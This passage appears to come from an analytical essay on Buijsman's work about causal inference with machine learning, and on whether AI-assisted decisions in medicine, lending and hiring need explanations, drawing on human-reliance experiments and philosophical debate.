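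Machine learning can be used to test for conditional independence. Sen and colleagues (2017) resampled part of their data so that two variables would be independent given a third, and trained a classifier to tell the resampled data from the rest. If the classifier does no better than chance, the two variables were probably already independent given the third. But Shah and Peters (2020) proved that no test of conditional independence is valid for all data. Also, when there are only two variables, no such test can show which one causes the other.

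Other methods score whole graphs by how well they fit the data. Kalainathan and colleagues (2018) trained networks to generate artificial data according to different candidate graphs, and another network to distinguish this data from the real data. The method selects the graph whose artificial data is hardest to distinguish. Over 100 runs on the same data, it found one true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times, and it included one false arrow 95 times. Buijsman calls the results of causal discovery explanations of how things actually work "if all goes well", a condition these runs often failed to meet.

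For the second step he recommends double machine learning, which uses two equations:

*y* = θ*T* + *g*(*X*) + *E*₁

*T* = *m*(*X*) + *E*₂

Here *y* is the outcome, *T* is the treatment, θ is the strength of its effect, *X* is the other variables that influence both *T* and *y*, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are errors. Suppose doctors give sicker patients more of a drug. From a patient's condition, one model predicts a dose of 10 mg and another predicts 14 days in hospital. The patient gets 12 mg and goes home after 11 days. The patient's condition doesn't explain the extra 2 mg or the 3 fewer days. If the same pattern holds across many patients, the drug shortens the stay by 1.5 days per milligram.

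Chernozhukov and colleagues showed in 2017 and 2018 that estimating θ from a single predictive model gives a systematically biased result, because such a model leaves out the second equation. The model can predict *y* very well even when its estimate of the effect of *X* includes part of the effect of *T*. This is the main technical result against using standard predictive models for causal inference. These models also contain no information about how their inputs affect each other, so they cannot replace the purpose-built models that help find a graph.

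Buijsman's best example is a study of oil spills by Cao and colleagues (2022). Double machine learning indicated that chemical dispersants make oil-degrading cells more abundant and more productive, and that these cells break down the oil faster. Dispersants sped up the breakdown in high-salinity water but slowed it in low-salinity water. People can understand this explanation even though the models behind it are opaque. However, the researchers drew the causal graph themselves, and machine learning estimated only the strengths of the effects in it.

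Meskhidze (2023) argues that PkANN, a network that predicts the large-scale distribution of matter in the universe, helps explain why our universe has the distribution it does. Buijsman replies that the explanation comes from the physical simulations on which PkANN was trained, and that PkANN only finds the values faster. A similar objection could be made to the oil study, where much of the explanation comes from the graph. But in that study, double machine learning added causal information that the graph lacked, the size of each effect.

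### What a predictive model can still contribute

Caruana and colleagues (2015) studied a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for those without it. The hospital sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they got better care. Buijsman uses the case to illustrate the bias that double machine learning removes. He calls the level of care a confounder, which he defines as a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. But asthma influences the level of care, which then influences survival, so the level of care doesn't fit his definition and the case illustrates a different problem. The model may be right about patients under the hospital's current policy, but it becomes dangerous when someone uses it to change that policy.

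Explainability tools can extract a causal graph from a machine-learning model. Geiger and colleagues (2021) guess a small set of equations for what a network does, match the variables to parts of the network, then intervene on both and compare the effects. Wu and colleagues tried this on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model had to answer yes only if a price fell within a given range. Equations with at most two intermediate variables matched its behaviour in 85 percent of the test cases.

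A graph extracted from a model can describe the model correctly and still be wrong about the world. A graph of the pneumonia model would show asthma protecting people, and a graph of a climate network that violates conservation of energy would violate it too. Buijsman therefore regards extracted graphs as candidate explanations that scientists have to test.

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, say that for such a test an explanation should predict something that its rivals rule out. "Asthma protects against pneumonia" and "patients with asthma get better care" both fit the hospital's records, but only the first implies that patients with asthma would still do better in a hospital that treated everyone alike.

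They also show that scientists can learn from a network without reconstructing its workings. When particle physicists removed certain physical information from a network's data, its performance collapsed. The physicists learned from this what information the network had been using, but not how.

### Can these models replace the older ones?

Traditional scientific models contain quantities such as temperature and equations for the processes that connect them. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, ask what scientists lose when they use a neural network instead. They treat neuroscience as a special case, because artificial neurons can represent real ones in simplified form. They are cautious even there, because changing a few pixels can make a network mistake a panda for a gibbon, an error that people don't make.

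In other sciences, accuracy on familiar cases may not carry over to new ones. A network that Rasp and colleagues built in 2018 for use in climate models was accurate on its test data but failed when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 degrees, beyond anything in its training data. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh attributes the failure to the network's lack of any representation of physical processes. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does much better, but researchers attribute this to a nearly complete library of known structures for single protein domains. It can correctly predict the fold of a haemoglobin chain without modelling the iron-containing molecule that the chain needs in order to exist in nature. It has learned to predict a protein's final shape, but this doesn't show biologists how the chain folds into it.

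Emily Sullivan offers the most prominent defence of such models. She thinks an opaque model can help us understand a phenomenon if enough evidence links the model to it. She cites a classifier for skin lesions, since doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to disease. She also points to Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which explains segregated neighbourhoods however one implements it. Räz and Beisbart reply that Schelling's model explains segregation because we know its rule: people move when too many of their neighbours belong to another group. We usually don't know the rule a neural network follows.

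Buijsman and Durán conclude that the debate has not yet produced a clear example of a causal explanation obtained from a machine-learning model. This is more cautious than Buijsman's paper from the previous year, which presented the oil study as such an example. They allow for other kinds of understanding, since a good classification can help biologists understand species better without explaining anything. On the separate question of whether scientists may trust the predictions, Durán defends computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable process justifies its results.

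Machine-learning models are often more accurate and less computationally demanding than traditional ones, and Buijsman and Durán expect scientists to keep using them. But the climate network and PkANN were both trained on the output of physical simulations. They can reduce the number of simulations scientists need to run, though scientists had to build those simulations before they could train the models.

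## When decisions made with AI need explanations

A scientist who doubts an unexplained prediction can usually test it, but a patient or loan applicant has to live with the decisions others base on it and may want reasons. Several philosophers think a system's record of accuracy is sufficient justification, but Buijsman disagrees.

### A good record in place of reasons

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma applied computational reliabilism to medicine in 2021. They hold that if a reliable system recommends a dose of chemotherapy, a doctor is justified in trusting that the dose is right, even if nobody can say how the system arrived at it. Reliability here depends on test results, on how people designed and maintained the system, and on what experts know about the subject. A program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a test and still be unreliable in this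 sense, because experts know that facial structure doesn't indicate criminality.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations would help. If a small decision tree is offered as an explanation of a network, the doctor needs a reason to believe that the tree describes the network correctly, and any tool used to check the tree would itself need checking. Buijsman (2023) replies in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* that this regress doesn't affect every tool. An engineer can confirm a counterfactual, for example, by running the network on the altered input.

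Alex John London (2019) argues from the history of medicine that hospitals should not give up accuracy for the sake of explanations, because this would lead to missed diagnoses. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. Some treatments backed by a convincing theory turned out to harm patients. Buijsman answers that explaining how a treatment works is different from explaining the decision to use it. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why she prescribed it, for instance because trials showed that it helps patients with the same symptoms. But that reason is itself a record of success, and a hospital could give a similar one for following an accurate network. The doctor can also explain why this patient resembles the ones in the trials, which the network's record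 alone does not show.

Maya Krishnan (2020) looks at other purposes that explanations might serve. She says one can find discrimination by comparing a system's results across groups and examining its training data, without knowing how the system works inside. Buijsman largely accepts this. Krishnan also thinks that when a doctor and a system disagree, it is enough to know which features each of them used. Buijsman objects that they may have used the same features and still reached opposite conclusions, a situation in which two doctors would ask each other why.

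A record also has to cover some range of cases. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman points out that an AI system is often reliable for one range of inputs but unreliable over all possible ones. He would count only cases that are similar to the actual input and lead to the same sort of belief. For example, if a network is right about 95 percent of all loan applicants but only 70 percent of the self-employed, the 70 percent figure is the relevant one for a self-employed applicant. We may need an explanation to find out which applicants the network treats as similar.

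### The person between the output and the outcome

In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) grants these critics, for the sake of argument, that a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. He leaves open whether reliability is enough to justify a belief. But in high-risk settings, rules such as the EU's AI Act commonly call for human oversight, so the system advises and a person decides. The system's accuracy then improves decisions only if that person shows appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

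His first piece of evidence is weaker than he suggests. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023) paid people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each person judged a review, saw the AI's verdict and could then change the answer. Buijsman reports that the AI was 86 percent accurate, yet people's accuracy fell from 55.5 percent to 53.9 percent after they saw its advice. But 86 percent is the AI's general accuracy. The researchers picked each person's 16 reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 50 percent.

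Buijsman leaves out the results of the experiment's second group, who saw which words had counted most towards the AI's verdict. Their score rose from 53.9 to 56.3 percent. That change differed significantly from the small fall in the group without explanations, although the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly. When people were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer 39 percent of the time with explanations and 30 percent without. Both groups resisted wrong advice about equally often. The study therefore provides little evidence about accurate advice, but it gives explanations some support.

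His other main example comes from a 2022 experiment. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, purely on the applicants' ability in mathematics. Recruiters received either no advice or advice of a stated accuracy. His regressions give these estimates:

| Accuracy of the advice | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
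| No advice | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

Buijsman says that recruiters did worse with the 85 percent advice than with the 75 percent advice. The gap in correct decisions is one percentage point and could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.5). The difference is borderline significant only on a scale that also counts how confident the recruiters were. The difference in time spent is much clearer. Dell'Acqua thus has good evidence that people look less carefully when they believe the advice is good, but weak evidence that they make worse decisions as a result.

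Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, instead concludes from the same numbers that people should be removed from simple prediction tasks like this one. The better system alone would have been right 85 percent of the time, and the recruiters lowered that to 74 percent. He also notes that the instructions praised the two systems in different words, which may have caused the difference between the groups. His proposal is awkward for Buijsman, because if people worsen the outcomes of an accurate system, a critic who cares only about outcomes can ask why they should stay involved.

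Other experiments confirm that people adjust poorly to a system's accuracy. Yin and colleagues (2019) told some participants that a model was right 95 percent of the time and others that it was right 60 percent of the time. The first group agreed with the model in 81 percent of cases and the second in 75 percent. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) examines how such figures affect reliance. According to Buijsman's later summary, people's own accuracy didn't differ significantly between levels of AI accuracy, and they always did worse than the system.

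Over-reliance can also do serious damage. In a 2023 study of 758 consultants at BCG, those who used GPT-4 on a business problem gave answers 23 percent worse than colleagues working without it. Consultants given brief training in using it did even worse. A reliabilist could fairly reply that GPT-4 wasn't reliable on that problem, because it lacked information it needed.

### Do explanations improve the decisions?

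Explanations won't necessarily help people who use accurate advice badly. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) observe that explanations have rarely made people and AI systems work better together, and newer results are not much more encouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it split up its advice. But they didn't help people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40 percent of the time without explanations and 38 percent with them.

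Research on language models has found similar results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers cited sources or the explanations contradicted themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who used the AI's explanations tended to report relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less, though this is only a correlation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an earlier experiment with hotel reviews and finds that people who knew the model's accuracy were better at judging when to follow it than people who saw heatmaps of important words.

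Buijsman replies that the explanations in most such studies don't explain. People who receive them are no better at predicting what the system will do, as van der Waa and colleagues found with insulin advice, so the studies can't show what effect real understanding would have. The reply is reasonable, but someone could use it to dismiss any disappointing result. A fair test would start with explanations that help people predict a system's outputs, and then measure whether their decisions improve.

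He also cites some successes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, and de Jong and colleagues (2025) used explanations designed to make the AI's answers easier to check, and found that over-reliance fell and performance improved. In an experiment by Spatola (2024), people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on it more, and kept doing so after its accuracy dropped. The more they had relied on it while it was accurate, the worse they did afterwards.

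These results support Buijsman's idea that good explanations save people effort when they check an output. But people can check an explained solution against the puzzle itself, whether or not the explanation describes how the chatbot found the solution. The evidence therefore supports answers that people can check much more strongly than it supports explanations of the system.

### Objecting to a decision

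Buijsman's second argument is that procedures stay good partly because people can challenge individual decisions, which he calls contestability. This argument doesn't depend on how people handle advice. If the bank recorded the loan applicant's debts wrongly, she needs to see the data it used. But the data may be right and the reasoning bad. Suppose the network counted her single year in the job against her, although she had left her previous employer for a better post. She can't challenge that reasoning unless she knows it affected the decision.

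Henin and Le Métayer (2021) propose that an applicant refused by a bank could suggest a different rule for decisions, and the bank would then have to show that its own rule is better overall. Buijsman likes the idea but doubts that it works for opaque models, because nobody knows exactly where the line between approval and refusal lies in such a model. Even if another model would have approved the applicant, someone would still have to explain why that model is better.

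Accountability raises a similar problem. After a mistake, someone should find out what went wrong and prevent it from happening again. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the colour and shape made the cause easy to guess, but most errors are subtler. Buijsman thinks explanations would allow more precise repairs, though he admits this may be partly wishful thinking, since developers can do little to a faulty network except retrain it. Mechanistic interpretability may eventually let them change specific parts, but such changes can have unintended side effects.

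Other philosophers think people are owed explanations even if outcomes would be no better. Kate Vredenburgh (2022) bases this on a right to informed self-advocacy, which covers planning one's life around the rules and holding others to account for mistakes. Vaassen (2022) argues that people can't shape their lives according to their own goals if they don't know how decisions about them are made. An applicant who doesn't know what counted against her can't tell whether to pay off her debts or stay longer in her job. Seth Lazar (2024) adds that AI systems give some people power over others, and that in a democracy those who hold such power must explain how they use it.

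Buijsman accepts these arguments, and they give him an answer to Collins, because a system that decides alone leaves people with nobody to ask for reasons. In 2024 he had proposed a form of transparency that meets some of these demands without explaining the model. An organisation would publish what its system is for, how the designers made that aim measurable, how well it performs, what biases it has and whether oversight and appeals work. The applicant could then object to the bank's use of the system, for example because it makes more mistakes about people like her. She still wouldn't know why it refused her, and it could be wrong about her even if it is acceptable overall.

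### Explaining the decision without explaining the AI

Since nobody can yet explain opaque models well enough, a strict requirement would rule them out for all high-risk decisions. Buijsman does not go that far, and concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, there is no argument from outcomes against using it. He proposes that people must be able to explain the decision, but not necessarily the AI. This works best when the AI answers a different question from the one the person has to decide.

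Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It lists hypotheses and suggests the tests that would reduce the doctor's uncertainty, instead of predicting whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor then bases the diagnosis on the test results and can explain it by citing them. But the system still influences which evidence the doctor sees. If it fails to suggest a test that would have revealed another illness, nobody may be able to say why. Buijsman assumes that doctors will remain good at choosing tests themselves.

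Zerilli and colleagues (2019) describe a health insurer that works much like the New Zealand one Buijsman praised in his TU Delft interview. Its system can approve claims but not reject them. Employees decide the remaining claims without its help, and still approve a good share of them. A bank could do the same with loans. Because the applicant scored 41, her form would go to a loan officer who doesn't see the score and has to justify any refusal.

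The breast-screening example fits the proposal less well. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) tested a procedure in Sweden in which one radiologist and an AI system, instead of the usual two radiologists, examine each scan independently. As Buijsman describes it, the woman goes to hospital for further tests if either of them flags her scan. The procedure saved a lot of work and made the screening more sensitive.

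Suppose the radiologist sees nothing unusual, the AI flags the scan, and the woman asks why she has to come back. The radiologist can only explain why he would not have recalled her. The doctor who does the follow-up can explain the eventual diagnosis, but not the recall. All anyone can tell her is that the system flagged her scan and has a good record, which is the answer Durán and Jongsma would give. Buijsman points out that a radiologist looks at every scan and another handles the follow-up. However, neither made the decision to recall her, which Buijsman himself calls high-stakes because false alarms can have very serious consequences.

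The hospital could ask a radiologist to look again at scans that only the AI flagged, and recall a woman only if the radiologist found a reason. But the radiologist would then be checking the AI's output, a role Buijsman wants people to avoid, and might dismiss some cancers the AI had found. It seems better to accept unexplained recalls because further tests will soon settle the matter, though this makes recalls an exception to his rule.

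### What to tell the patient at number 57

The insurer can automate approvals because paying one claim doesn't harm anyone else who files one. This isn't possible when goods are scarce. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, imagine an algorithm that ranks 100 patients waiting for a kidney and puts a patient called Tom at number 57. Each patient it ranks above Tom moves him further down the list, so the hospital can't automate only the favourable decisions and leave the unfavourable ones to people.

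Babic and colleagues think that Tom has a right to a justification, not an explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which led someone to a decision, from normative reasons, which count in favour of it. Tools such as LIME and SHAP are meant to give motivating reasons, but they only fit a simpler model to the output afterwards. A hospital can give Tom normative reasons by comparing his need and his chances of a successful transplant with those of other patients. Similarly, an appeal court reviews the reasons a trial judge gave, not what really moved the judge. Transparency alone wouldn't satisfy Tom, because nobody should trust an algorithm that marks down patients for driving red sports cars, even if it does so openly and everyone understands it.

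Both proposals make people responsible for giving the reasons, but they differ on whether those reasons must have influenced the decision. Suppose the algorithm ranked Tom low because of his postcode, but the hospital can defend his ranking by citing his age. That defence may be sound, yet Tom can't object to the use of his postcode if nobody knows about it. Babic and colleagues would look for such faults in the overall results, for instance by comparing racial groups, but this could miss an error that affects only a few patients. They also admit that an appeal court would care about evidence that the judge took a bribe, so motives sometimes matter even in their own example.

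In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) argues that the explanations XAI can provide are never ethically necessary. He says that when doctors can check an output, they don't need to know what produced it. For example, a biopsy shows whether a mole is cancerous, regardless of why the algorithm flagged it. This argument supports recalling a woman because of an AI flag alone, but it doesn't help a woman whose cancer both the radiologist and the AI missed, because a scan judged clear doesn't lead to a biopsy.

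Nobody can check in the same way whether a firm hired the best candidate, since people disagree about what should count. Robbins thinks the reasons matter a great deal in such cases, but that XAI can't supply them. He argues that XAI is an attempt to translate patterns that have no equivalent in human language, and that nobody can judge a translation without knowing the original. This argument overlooks counterfactuals, which an engineer can test directly on the model. His other worry is harder to answer. A network may use some combination of name and address as a stand-in for race, and an engineer has to suspect the combination before testing it.

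Robbins also argued in 2019 that explanations are useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and that those people could program them into an ordinary algorithm instead. Buijsman replies that we can tell whether someone drives well without being able to write down rules for driving. Babic and colleagues also reject the argument, because a law school may know that only grades and test scores should count but still need machine learning to weigh them.

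Robbins now recommends avoiding opaque models wherever people need to be able to interpret the result. Buijsman would still let a bank use one to approve loans, as long as a loan officer decides every refusal independently and can explain it.
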